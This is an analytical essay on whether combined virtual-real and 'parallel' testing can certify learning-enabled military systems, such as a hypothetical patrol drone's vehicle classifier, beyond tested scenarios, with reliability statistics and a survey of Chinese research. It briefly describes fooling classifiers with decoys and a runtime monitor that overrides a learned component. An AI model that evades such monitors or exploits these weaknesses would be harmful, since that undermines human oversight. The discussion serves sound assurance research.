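# Whether combined virtual and real testing can certify behaviour beyond specified scenarios

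## What certification asks of a learning system

Combined virtual-real testing evaluates vehicles, weapons and other machines by running simulated elements and real hardware together or exchanging results between them. Chinese military and civilian researchers propose an adaptive form, parallel testing, in which an artificial system and the real one run side by side and are used to correct each other. They intend it for learning-enabled systems, whose behaviour depends on components trained from data, whether or not the system keeps learning in service. Its advocates expect it to reveal behaviour that no test plan listed.

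Certification is a formal judgement by an authority, based on evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. In armed forces, most of that evidence comes from test and evaluation (in Chinese, *shiyan jianding*), the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether equipment meets its requirements. A test method can be very good at exposing faults and still not give the authority grounds for a certificate, because a certificate covers every use within its terms, including uses that were never tested. How far combined virtual and real testing can support certifying those untested uses depends on what the authority wants to assert.

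### From requirement to verdict

The traditional procedure begins with written requirements. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), these are in theory enough for an outside party to design an acceptable system and for a test organisation to build tests that show whether the system meets them. Testers turn each requirement into scenarios, which are test situations with parameters such as positions, speeds, weather and the actions of others. They run the trials and compare the results with a threshold they set beforehand, and the authority accepts or rejects the equipment.

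Chinese air-to-air missiles are a simple example of the procedure. A new missile once had to be fired eight times at a moving target before mass production. Chen reports in *China steps up number of missile tests in drive to boost reliability* that the requirement has since risen to 15 firings, and that other checks, such as resistance to electromagnetic pulses, bring the total to about 20 tests.

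A demonstration of this kind is a statistical hypothesis test, and the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British handbook on reliability and maintainability, classifies it as one. The tester decides in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, and accepts some risk of failing good equipment or passing bad. Suppose the rule is 15 firings and no failures. A missile that works 90 percent of the time then passes with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent, while one that works 99 percent of the time passes with probability 86 percent. Li and Li (2021), in *Reliability Analyzing on Missile's Number Using in Manufacture Finalization Firing Test*, found that a missile exactly as reliable as its design goal would probably fail a firing scheme the customer had recommended, because the scheme mistakenly used the goal for a mature missile as the minimum acceptable reliability.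 They propose deriving the number of missiles and permitted failures from the actual minimum instead.

Counting successes works for such equipment because engineers can name the conditions that affect a missile's flight (range, altitude, temperature, target speed) and can usually expect performance to change gradually between the values they test. The British manual's plans also apply only if the events in question occur at a rate that testers can treat as constant.

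### The stages of Chinese military testing

Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed China's current rules on testing military equipment in February 2022. The regulation has 56 articles in 11 chapters, took effect on 10 February and is the fundamental rule for this work, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, says its purpose is to improve the capability of weapons developed in China. In *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, an analyst at a Beijing military think tank told Chan that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) makes the final decision because it is the consumer, which would make the PLA both the judge of a weapon's fitness for use and its user.

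These announcements do not list the test stages. The usual sequence of performance test, operational test and in-service assessment comes from Chinese professional usage, and the published summaries of the regulation neither confirm nor contradict it.

A performance test checks equipment against its technical specification, mostly under controlled conditions. An operational test assesses the equipment's effectiveness and suitability for its mission in a near-combat environment and against opposition. This definition comes from Wang (2019), a researcher in a PLA unit, whose *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* surveys foreign trials of electronic-warfare equipment. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment* describes operational testing as a newly required and extremely difficult step for Chinese space systems.

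An operational test can produce a graded judgement of merit rather than a count of hits. In *Condition Setting and Result Evaluation of Air-to-Air Missile Combat Test*, Wang and Yuan (2025) derive weights for combat effectiveness and combat suitability with a fuzzy version of quality function deployment, a technique that turns users' priorities into weights on technical measures. The weighted result does not estimate how often the missile will fail.

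In-service assessment follows once troops have the equipment. *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects* (Zhou, 2022), a paper from the PLA's armoured forces academy, explains how assessors would collect data while units using the equipment carry out their ordinary readiness duty, training, exercises and maintenance, without staging separate trials. The paper also gives a clear example of a scenario list. For the long-distance transport of an infantry fighting vehicle, it lists terrain, time of day, weather and threat as the outside factors. Time of day matters because unloading the vehicle from a railway wagon takes a different amount of time at night. To keep the work manageable, assessors usually give each factor only two values.

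They then use an orthogonal table, a standard tool of experimental design, to reduce the number of combinations. Four factors with three values each produce 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which the table reduces to nine runs in which every pairing of values of any two factors occurs exactly once. Nine runs can yield at most nine independent quantities. The overall average uses one and the separate effects of the four factors use two each, which leaves none for detecting whether two factors matter only in combination. Larger tables can include such interactions, but Zhou advises using the smallest table that meets the need.

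### What a trained component changes

For example, a patrol drone might fly a set route along a border road, using a trained classifier to sort what its camera sees into military vehicles, civilian vehicles and everything else. When the classifier classifies a vehicle as military, the drone leaves its route, follows the vehicle and sends the vehicle's position to a second drone. The authority worries most that the classifier will mistake a civilian truck for a military vehicle.

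Zhou's factors still apply to this drone, but they no longer describe its input. A small grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ values. Most of these are noise that no camera will record, but the rest are still far too many to list, and testers cannot assume that the classifier treats similar images alike. The Department of Defense warns that small, clever changes to the input can easily deceive machine-learning components. Failures may well come from interactions of the kind that the nine-run table leaves out, such as a low sun that causes errors only when the road is wet.

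Opponents and other drones also make certification harder. An opponent who learns what the classifier responds to can paint a truck or build a decoy to fool it, so the situations the drone faces depend partly on its own weaknesses. The second drone acts on the first one's reports, so an error that would do little harm in one aircraft may send both after the wrong vehicle. This is a simple case of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a group or whole system that isn't obvious from testing its parts alone. US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic testing that includes "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

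The requirements are also hard to write. The Department of Defense considers requirements for hardware, power and communications tractable, but often not those for autonomous behaviour. Its example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If engineers write the rule in detail, they end up either with a contradiction, since the arm may not touch objects but must grasp one, or with a list of forbidden objects that cannot include everything that might enter the workspace. If they remove whatever they cannot test, the designer has too little to work from. A rule that the patrol drone must never label a civilian vehicle as military has the same defect, because nobody can list every civilian vehicle, load and modification it might see. The guidebook attributes the problem to uncertain environments, since the people writing the requirements cannot know in detail which scenarios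 the system will encounter.

Software updates also complicate certification. Developers may retrain the drone's classifier every few weeks, and each new version can misclassify images that the old one handled correctly. A certificate based on trials of the old version then needs new evidence. The US guidebook therefore recommends that testers move from separate stages to continuous testing, from early research through service.

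### Simulated and real elements in one test

Chinese military testers describe a similar difficulty. Tang (2024), in *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal*, writes that evaluation of single weapons is mature in China but that present practice cannot meet newer demands. Tang recommends combining virtual and real tests across all stages. Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Digital Testing and Evaluation*, describe this as part of a longer shift from physical to digital and eventually "intelligent" testing.

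Several techniques go under these names:

- A simulation is a computer model that stands in for a system, its surroundings or both. It can run thousands of cases that would be slow, costly or dangerous to stage.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real components receive simulated inputs and their outputs feed back into the simulation. The drone's actual flight computer, for example, could process synthetic camera images on a bench.
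- Live-virtual-constructive testing links real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulators (virtual) and simulated forces under computer control (constructive) in one exercise.
- A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date with that system's data. A twin of one patrol drone would reflect its own worn motor and slightly misaligned camera.

Virtual testing is attractive partly because it saves time and money. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, built digital models of the terrain, environment and other elements of an operational test, and made them more credible through repeated modelling, testing and verification. In their trial case, the digital test was shorter and cheaper than one with real equipment. Those savings help an authority only to the extent that the model is accurate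 about the behaviour being certified. The difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in reality is called the sim-to-real gap. For an image classifier, the gap may come from details that a flight simulator never needed, such as glare or the texture of mud. A model that predicts the drone's fuel consumption well may still produce unrealistic images of trucks. For this reason, US military rules require a simulation to be accredited for a specific intended use.

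### Three goals for a test campaign

A Department of Defense guidebook describes a case in which commanders urgently want to use an autonomous system in a coming operation. The system could save lives, but it has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The guidebook raises the question of whether using it would be ethical but does not answer it. An authority facing that decision about the patrol drone could ask its testers to find unlisted failures, estimate a failure rate, or guarantee how the drone will behave in conditions outside the tests, and each request requires different evidence.

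The test space is every scenario that a given simulator or test plan can represent. The operational distribution is the situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. A drone's simulator might be able to vary haze, sun angle and vehicle type, while the test plan never combines thick haze, a low sun and a fuel truck. That combination is unlisted but still inside the test space, so a program that varies the settings automatically can reach it. A farm trailer stacked with irrigation pipes, which might resemble a rocket launcher from above, is outside the test space if the simulator has no such object. "Beyond specified scenarios" can refer to either case, and a method that handles the fuel truck may not help with the trailer.

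To find failures nobody listed, testers need a search that can depart from the written plan, a reliable way to recognise a failure, and a means of repeating the case with the real drone. One confirmed misidentification proves that the fault exists, so the search doesn't have to match the mix of images the drone would see on patrol, and a good one will spend most of its time on difficult images. If the classifier gets 300 of 1,000 such images wrong, engineers learn where it is weak but almost nothing about how often it will err on patrol. A search that finds no failures is useful evidence only if the testers have some measure of how well the same search finds known faults.

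**Estimating the failure rate over the operational distribution.** Here the frequencies matter as much as the errors. The rate is

p = Σ q(s) · f(s)

where q(s) is the share of sightings of kind *s* and f(s) is the chance that the classifier gets that kind wrong. Say it errs once in 1,000 sightings in clear light and once in 20 in haze. If a tenth of all sightings occur in haze, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6 errors in 1,000. In a season when haze accounts for four tenths of sightings, the same drone makes about 21 errors in 1,000, and the constant rate that the British manual asks for has gone. The evidence for this goal is therefore a large sample of correctly labelled sightings, drawn at the frequencies of real use or reweighted to match them. Where the sightings are simulated, testers also have to show that the error rates carry over to the real camera. Wartime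 frequencies are hard to come by in advance, and an opponent has every reason to change them.

**Guaranteeing behaviour outside the test space.** More trials of the same kind cannot provide this guarantee. Two classifiers could agree on every image the simulator can produce and still disagree about the farm trailer, and no test within that space would reveal the difference. The US guidebook states, "Proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist." Some hazards are unknown unknowns, which testers have neither listed nor represented in their models. A guarantee therefore needs an additional premise that connects tested conditions with untested ones. The premise could be a mathematical bound on how the classifier responds to a defined range of changes in the image, or an enforceable limit on where and when the drone flies. It could also come from runtime assurance, in which a simpler,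 verified monitor takes over when a learned component leaves safe limits. Such a monitor can keep the drone inside its patrol area whatever the classifier outputs, but checking the classifier's label for a truck is much harder because the monitor would have to recognise trucks itself.

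## What Chinese researchers claim for parallel testing

Parallel testing came out of research on self-driving cars. Li Li of Tsinghua University, Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three colleagues laid the groundwork in *Intelligence testing for autonomous vehicles* (2016). Testers at the time had two approaches. Scenario-based testing puts a car into a traffic situation and checks whether it copes, while functionality-based testing checks single abilities, such as reading a road sign. The researchers saw shortcomings in both and combined them. They drew a diagram of what makes up driving intelligence, then used it to design test tasks and judge the results. They claim, with supporting experiments, that this gives a quantitative test of a vehicle's intelligence.

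*Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science Robotics*, describes a "self-driven closed-loop" system. It is self-driven because it produces its own next tests, and closed-loop because the results of one round shape the next. Li, Wang and colleagues claim that the system carries out more challenging tests and so speeds up the evaluation and development of autonomous vehicles. Harder, faster tests can expose more faults per week, but they don't show how often a car would fail on ordinary roads.

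### How the loop runs

The method is one application of a broader scheme of Fei-Yue Wang's, ACP, which stands for artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces*, explain the scheme for road vehicles. Applied to the patrol drone, a parallel test would go roughly like this:

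1. Engineers build an artificial system: the road, the weather, the camera, the drone. They model drivers and soldiers as software agents, each type with its own properties and rules, so that traffic develops from the agents' interactions without a script.
2. A program generates tasks, for instance a fuel truck approaching in haze under a low sun.
3. The simulated drone attempts the tasks. These are the computational experiments, and each one represents a hypothetical situation.
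4. The real drone attempts a selection of them over a test road. One truck may be real, while a computer adds others to the camera feed.
5. Engineers compare the two. When the artificial and real systems stop running in step, Wang, Huang and colleagues treat the mismatch as a newly identified problem, and the cycle starts again. Suppose the simulated drone recognises the truck at 800 metres and the real one only at 500. The simulated haze may be too thin, and engineers correct it.
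6. The program makes the tasks harder, concentrating on conditions in which the drone failed or barely passed.

The fifth step is the best argument for the method, because an ordinary simulation has no equivalent. If the real drone happens to fly over the farm trailer that the simulator lacked, engineers can expand the test space by adding the trailer to the artificial system. The program can then try it in haze, at dusk and beside real rocket launchers.

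A mismatch between simulation and flight can appear only in conditions where the real drone has flown, and real flights are scarce. Once engineers have tuned the simulated haze until simulation and flight agree, the agreement on those flights no longer shows how accurate the model is. To measure its accuracy, they need flights that they did not use for tuning.

In *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish parallel systems from digital twins. They say a twin only describes the real system, while a parallel system also predicts the real system's behaviour and sends guidance back to it. They write that real and virtual test grounds can update each other in cycles, which makes the virtual scenarios more authentic, "so the test in virtual testing ground can show the performance of autonomous driving".

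Any reduction in real trials depends on that claim, and the open problems listed in the survey weaken it. Hu and colleagues report that current methods suit the specific scenarios researchers designed them for and do worse on other tasks. They also call for a way to quantify the gap between simulation and reality, so researchers can compare environments and applications. Without such a measure, an authority cannot tell how well a virtual pass predicts real performance. Parallel systems also produce large volumes of redundant data, from which engineers still have to extract a precise representation of the physical system.

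### Situations that have never happened

Wang, Huang and colleagues name two concerns about training vehicles in virtual environments. The vehicle may do worse in the physical world than in the virtual one, and it may meet dangerous situations it has never encountered. High-precision models such as digital twins address the first concern. For the second, they rely on generative AI, which they say can produce rare real-world cases and "even the traffic situations that never happened before", so that vehicles can prepare for them.

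This is the boldest claim in the civilian literature, and it is easy to overinterpret, because a traffic situation can be entirely new and still consist of familiar parts. In the artificial transport system that the same researchers describe, each kind of road user has its own type of agent, which follows specific rules. Cyclists, lorries and pedestrians can meet in ways that nobody has recorded, and a program that finds the dangerous meetings is valuable, but a kind of road user that no agent represents won't appear. Generative models loosen this limit, since they can generate objects that no engineer modelled by hand. How much they loosen it is an empirical question, which one could answer by taking accidents that happened after the generator was finished and counting how many of them it had already produced.

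Li Li, Nanning Zheng and Fei-Yue Wang are more careful in *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing and Its Application for Intelligent Vehicles* (2021). They borrow from "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory that relates the size of a sample to the confidence one may place in conclusions from it, and study how the number of sampled scenarios affects testing. They conclude that intelligent vehicles are testable if the scenarios are well defined and appropriately sampled. Both conditions are demanding. The farm trailer scenario doesn't meet the first until somebody defines it. The harder tests that make the loop attractive also make the second difficult to meet, because a sample chosen for difficulty no longer resembles ordinary use unless testers reweight it.

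Using one environment for both training and testing creates another difficulty. In *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to build a single space for training, testing and evaluating a vehicle's "cognitive" abilities, such as reasoning about a scene. They expect the work to offer technical support and a feasible path towards such vehicles. If the same generator supplies both the training and test cases, a vehicle may pass because it has learned patterns specific to that generator. Testers would need to keep some cases out of training, preferably cases from another source.

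The press makes larger claims than the journals. In *Traffic Safety Test System Gets Smart*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Lu and Wang (2026) credit Zhao Xiangmo and a team at Chang'an University with creating a "limitless" test environment in a limited physical space. Cars drive on a real road while a communications network sends them virtual pedestrians and extreme weather. Lu and Wang report that on a 52-kilometre test road in Shandong, the team takes three days to complete scenario tests that would take half a year by traditional methods. Testing about 60 times faster is a large practical gain, but it doesn't widen the range of what the system can represent.

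Zhao says that self-driving cars would have to cover billions of kilometres on open roads to experience all possible scenarios. The system has completed more than 120,000 hours of "equivalent testing". If that means hours of ordinary driving at 60 kilometres an hour, it comes to 7.2 million kilometres, less than one percent of one billion. The article also says that the team found early on that the simulator's motion platform was too imprecise and severely distorted the model of the vehicle's dynamics, and redesigned the testing system as a result.

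Others are building similar facilities. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform with more than ten types of virtual and physical elements. The platform uses adversarial tests and "parallel deduction" to speed up fault detection. In *Can combined virtual-real testing speed up autonomous vehicle testing?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report field experiments with automatic emergency braking at Chang'an University.

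### The military versions

The civilian and military work shares people as well as vocabulary. Fei-Yue Wang co-authored *Parallel unmanned command and control system based on PREA loop* (2025), which applies the parallel idea to commanding unmanned forces. In *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, Dong, Guo and Wang of the Academy of Army Armored Force in Beijing used the idea to train troops, with a "semi-physical" layer between the real and virtual layers.

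Dong and Guo later worked with Liu Dayong to extend the approach from training to testing. In *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) consider the traditional test system inadequate for intelligent unmanned equipment. They propose to test it throughout its life in a "parallel battlefield" that joins physical, virtual and cognitive battlefields. The virtual battlefield mirrors the physical one in detail. Red and blue sides fight in simulation, engineers use the outcomes to improve the models, and what the system learns there transfers to the real equipment. The physical and virtual battlefields are meant to drive each other, as in the civilian loop, but the test now includes an opponent.

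Two features of their architecture matter for certification. The first is the red-blue contest, which could expose weaknesses that an enemy would exploit and a fixed test plan would miss, provided the simulated enemy is inventive enough. The second is "confidence analysis", which an authority would need to judge how far to trust a virtual result. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the architecture effectively meets the need to evaluate and upgrade unmanned systems in repeated rounds. They support this with an account of the key technologies and a feasibility analysis, and offer the architecture as a reference for building a testing system. This is evidence that the architecture could be built, but a claim about how weapons behave after being tested in it would need trials.

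China may also be unable to build such a battlefield soon. In *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield*, Qian, Wang and Lu of the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute compare present capabilities with actual needs, find gaps and analyse their causes. They define the digital parallel battlefield as a precise mapping from physical to digital space and expect it to go beyond the traditional limits of simulation.

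Dang, Yu and Yang (2024) give a more concrete example in *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin*. They compare digital twins with parallel experiments, combine the two, and design a digital test scheme for a satellite. They then check the confidence and reliability of the digital model in two typical test scenarios. The results are meant to supply data for designing future orbital missions and evaluating performance in orbit.

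This treatment suits a satellite well. Nobody can rehearse a whole mission in orbit before launch, and the mechanics of a satellite's motion are well understood, so it may be reasonable to trust the model somewhat between two successful checks. The patrol drone's classifier has no comparable physics behind it, so successful checks in clear light and in haze would provide little evidence of how it would classify a snow-covered truck.

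Gu, Li and Wang (2024), of the PLA's Unit 91404 in Qinhuangdao, argue in *Reflections on the Test Evaluation of Military Intelligent Equipment* that testers should assess what the added intelligence contributes to the equipment's capability. Their framework covers specification tests, assessment of ability and evaluation of the equipment's state. They also propose a platform for grading levels of intelligence and a "small circle" closed loop for verification.

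An increment helps a buyer choose between the drone with its classifier and a cheaper drone without one. But it can hide the errors an authority fears most. If the classifier raises the share of military vehicles found from 60 to 90 percent but sends the second drone after a civilian truck once a month, the increment is still large and positive, and the monthly error hardly affects it.

Some Chinese groups have gone beyond proposing frameworks to build platforms and run trials. In their digital trial, Zhong and colleagues repeatedly verified the model, which resembles the fifth step of the loop. *Research on Integration of Virtual-real Hybrid Simulation Experiment Environment for Unmanned Swarm* presents an environment for testing groups of drones and demonstrates its feasibility in a cooperative search trial. In *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*,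 Xue and Pan of the drone-testing company ASN UAV Test Jingbian describe a platform they built to combine live, virtual and constructive elements. They say virtual experiments can make up for the shortcomings of physical ones.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the clearest engineering example in *Design of the Autonomous Navigation Test System for Unmanned Surface Vehicle*. They say that testing uncrewed boats at sea is slow and expensive, and that pure simulation reproduces a boat's motion poorly. They therefore simulate the mission scene and the boat's sensors, but keep real equipment in the loop for the drive system and the dynamics of the hull in water. Software aligns the position and attitude of the virtual boat with those of the real one as it moves. They report that simulation experiments show the test system is correct and reasonable.

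This division uses real hardware where simulation is weakest, which makes sense for testing how the boat handles. For testing a trained classifier, the weakest part of the simulation is usually the images. If the patrol drone were tested with the same division, it would have real propellers but synthetic pictures of trucks, and the errors that most worry the authority would depend on those pictures. "Combined" testing can therefore mean very different things, depending on which components are real.

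Sun and Zheng identify technical breakthroughs that digital testing still needs in design, modelling, implementation and application. They also describe the prospects for theory, talent, standards and industrial use.

### Swarms and emergent capability

The frankest Chinese assessment concerns swarms, groups of drones that coordinate without a central controller. *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2020), from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, says China had done almost no research on testing swarms for autonomous cooperative combat. It reports that China had facilities for checking single indicators and performance figures, but lacked methods and environments for checking the capability of a swarm as a whole.

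The review lists four gaps between China and the United States: theory, standards, test environments, and methods for evaluating cooperative combat capability. Chinese teams had mostly built demonstration environments, each for one application and one algorithm, and much of the work was duplicated. In the six years since the review, groups such as the one behind the cooperative search trial have started to close the gap in test environments.

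Liang and colleagues treat emergence as the purpose of a swarm. They describe a swarm as more than a formation of drones, with a capability greater than the sum of its members' capabilities. When the drones are properly coupled, the group gains a new ability or an existing one changes in kind. They attribute this to the way the drones' functions combine, the group's spatial arrangement and the battlefield environment. Because the capability arises in a contest, testers must evaluate the swarm as a whole, in motion and against opposition, rather than add up results for single drones.

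Their own example is detecting stealth aircraft. One aircraft sends out a radar signal and others receive the echo from different directions. The team expressed detection ability as a function of the distances and angles between the transmitter and receivers, and found that a better arrangement improves it greatly. Four receivers to one transmitter generally gave good results. The ability is emergent in their sense because it belongs to the group, and they could measure it because they knew in advance which ability to look for.

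The same holds for their measure of how well a swarm's communications survive losses. They give each drone *i* an influence score based on its number of links and on how much the network's efficiency drops without it, and divide by the total so that the shares Sᵢ add up to 1. The measure is an entropy,

D = −Σ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ

which is highest when influence is spread evenly and no single loss is especially damaging. For 100 drones the maximum is ln 100, about 4.61. The team generated two random networks of 100 drones, with scores of 4.41 and 4.49, and removed drones one after another, first at random and then deliberately. The network with the higher score kept the larger connected group throughout. Two networks are a small sample, and a drone counts as linked whenever another is within range, which leaves out jamming and terrain. The measure does what they intended, which is to rank designs on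 a property that they had named beforehand.

An authority has the opposite worry about emergence, that drones which each behave acceptably will compound each other's mistakes. Scores for detection or connectivity don't measure this. Liang and colleagues do recognise the danger in their summary of American concerns, which they share. They write that testers cannot search all the relations between an AI system's inputs and outputs, so its behaviour in combat is hard to predict or explain. They add that a group of autonomous systems may develop cooperation, competition and mutual learning that existing methods evaluate poorly.

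The researchers' remedy for algorithms resembles the civilian loop but lacks its automatic feedback. Testers define indicators, assemble real and simulated data, run the algorithm in simulation under extreme conditions, and finish with operational trials. They want to learn where the algorithm works well, where it works badly and which samples make it fail. However, the researchers' definition of swarm evaluation starts from a set war scenario.

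The doubts have persisted in later work. In *Research on Theoretical Framework of Simulative Experiment Evalution for Intelligent Unmanned Swarm*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that the theory of swarm experiments lags behind the technology. They consider swarm experiments neither repeatable nor generalizable, which they see as a challenge to the field's basic theory and methods. They propose four levels of experiment: single technologies, equipment, swarms and systems of systems.

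The two defects cause different problems. If a swarm acts differently each time it starts from the same position, engineers will struggle to reproduce a failure and find its cause. They can still use statistics to estimate how often the swarm fails from that position, provided they can do enough runs. If results don't generalize, more runs provide evidence only about the position tested. There is then no basis for certifying behaviour from other positions, and a series of experiments won't provide one unless something links behaviour at one stage to behaviour at the next.

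In a review of the field, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) complain of unclear indicators, vague standards and backward methods. Unclear indicators are an especially awkward problem for parallel testing, because a program that makes tests harder needs a difficulty score to guide it, and testers cannot define that score without specifying what counts as a bad outcome for a swarm.

### Which goal each claim serves

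Most of these claims are about finding failures or building the means to find them. A few are relevant to estimating failure rates, usually because they concern the model's accuracy.

| Work | What it offers as support | Main claim | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A test system for vehicles | Harder tests speed up evaluation | Finding failures |
| *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing* | Theory | Vehicles are testable if scenarios are well defined and properly sampled | Estimating rates, within the defined scenarios |
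| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Framework | AI can generate situations that never happened | Finding failures |
| Lu and Wang | Report on a working test road | Three days replace half a year | Finding failures, faster |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Architecture and feasibility analysis | Meets the need for repeated evaluation and upgrading | Finding failures; confidence analysis could help with rates |
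| Dang and colleagues | Satellite example, two scenarios | The digital model is reliable | Groundwork for estimating rates |
| Gu and colleagues | Framework and platform proposal | Tests can assess what intelligence adds | None directly; measures benefit |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Simulation experiments | The test system for boats is correct and reasonable | Groundwork for finding failures |
| Liang and colleagues | Review with small simulations | Testing can map where swarm algorithms fail | Finding failures |

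The third goal, guaranteeing behaviour outside the tested conditions, does not appear in the last column. "Limitless" road conditions and situations that never happened come closest in wording, but both describe what a generator can produce. Neither gives a reason to think that results from the generated cases would hold for cases the generator does not produce.

None of these works states as a result that parallel testing can certify a system for conditions outside the tests. The military authors do write about *shiyan jianding* (testing and appraisal), so they plainly want their methods to inform the PLA's decisions on equipment. Xue and Pan call testing and appraisal the last hurdle before a drone reaches the market or the battlefield. Lu and Wang report that 16 domestic and international regulations have adopted some of the Chang'an system's standards. This is the closest any of the works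 comes to official acceptance, and that acceptance concerns how to run a test.

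## How much failure-free testing is needed, and how much simulation saves

An authority that wants a failure rate for the patrol drone has to decide how many vehicles the drone must label correctly in trials, and how many of those trials may be simulated. A short calculation gives the first number. The second depends on how closely simulated results match live ones, and on whether the failures are common enough to appear in live trials.

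### The three-over-p rule

Assume that the drone mislabels a civilian vehicle as military with probability p at each sighting, and that sightings are independent. The chance of n sightings without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, testers choose n so that a drone with exactly that rate would get through without an error at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

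The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 sightings without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. In general, n trials without an error support an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. If all 15 firings of a new Chinese missile succeed, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 18 percent.

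If a patrol passes 20 civilian vehicles, collecting 2,995 sightings takes about 150 patrols, which is feasible for a military. The sightings must be separate, however. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 2,995 images in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same truck. Testers also need correct labels, and conditions must occur as often in the tests as in real use, since 150 patrols in a clear June would reveal little about performance in haze.

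A rule that permits no errors also rejects many good drones. A drone that errs once in 2,000 sightings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. The authority could allow one error, but it would then need about 4,740 sightings for the same confidence.

### Rates too low to demonstrate

For road deaths, the rule requires more test miles than any developer could drive before launch. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

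The failure-free case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years at the human rate. Safer cars would have to drive even further to produce the same number of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a failure-free test for injuries takes only a few million miles.

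Fleets have grown much larger since then. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that rate, a large commercial fleet can reach 275 million miles within several years. But most of those miles come from carrying passengers, after an authority has already allowed the cars on the road.

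*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches a more pessimistic result for the computers that control aircraft and reactors. It considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

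They then checked two possible shortcuts, one of which was a reliability growth model. This model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolates it to predict the rate after the latest repair. By the curve's estimate for one experimental program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

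The other shortcut was to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a minute, and assumed testers could run it at 1,000 times normal speed. Finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program. They added that testers must decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why better statistics would not remove the problem. Someone who knows nothing else about a system and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give the probability of its surviving another t hours as

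R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and the same confidence in a billion future hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

Debugging brings diminishing returns because engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also noted that engineers can build a mechanical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet in use, and rely on it to withstand lower stress. Software, including a trained classifier, has no such margin because it fails on particular combinations of events.

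Redundancy may not reduce the testing needed, because redundant systems can fail on the same inputs. If the drone carried two classifiers that each erred once in 1,000 sightings, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. A farm trailer stacked with pipes might well fool both classifiers, so testers would have to measure the joint error rate directly, which again takes about three million sightings.

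### What prior evidence contributes

The 95 percent in the rule means that a bad drone would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time, not that a drone which passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. If only one design in ten meets the requirement, every good design passes, and the rest are exactly at the limit, then out of 100 designs the test would pass ten good ones and, on average, between four and five bad ones, so nearly a third of those that pass should have failed.

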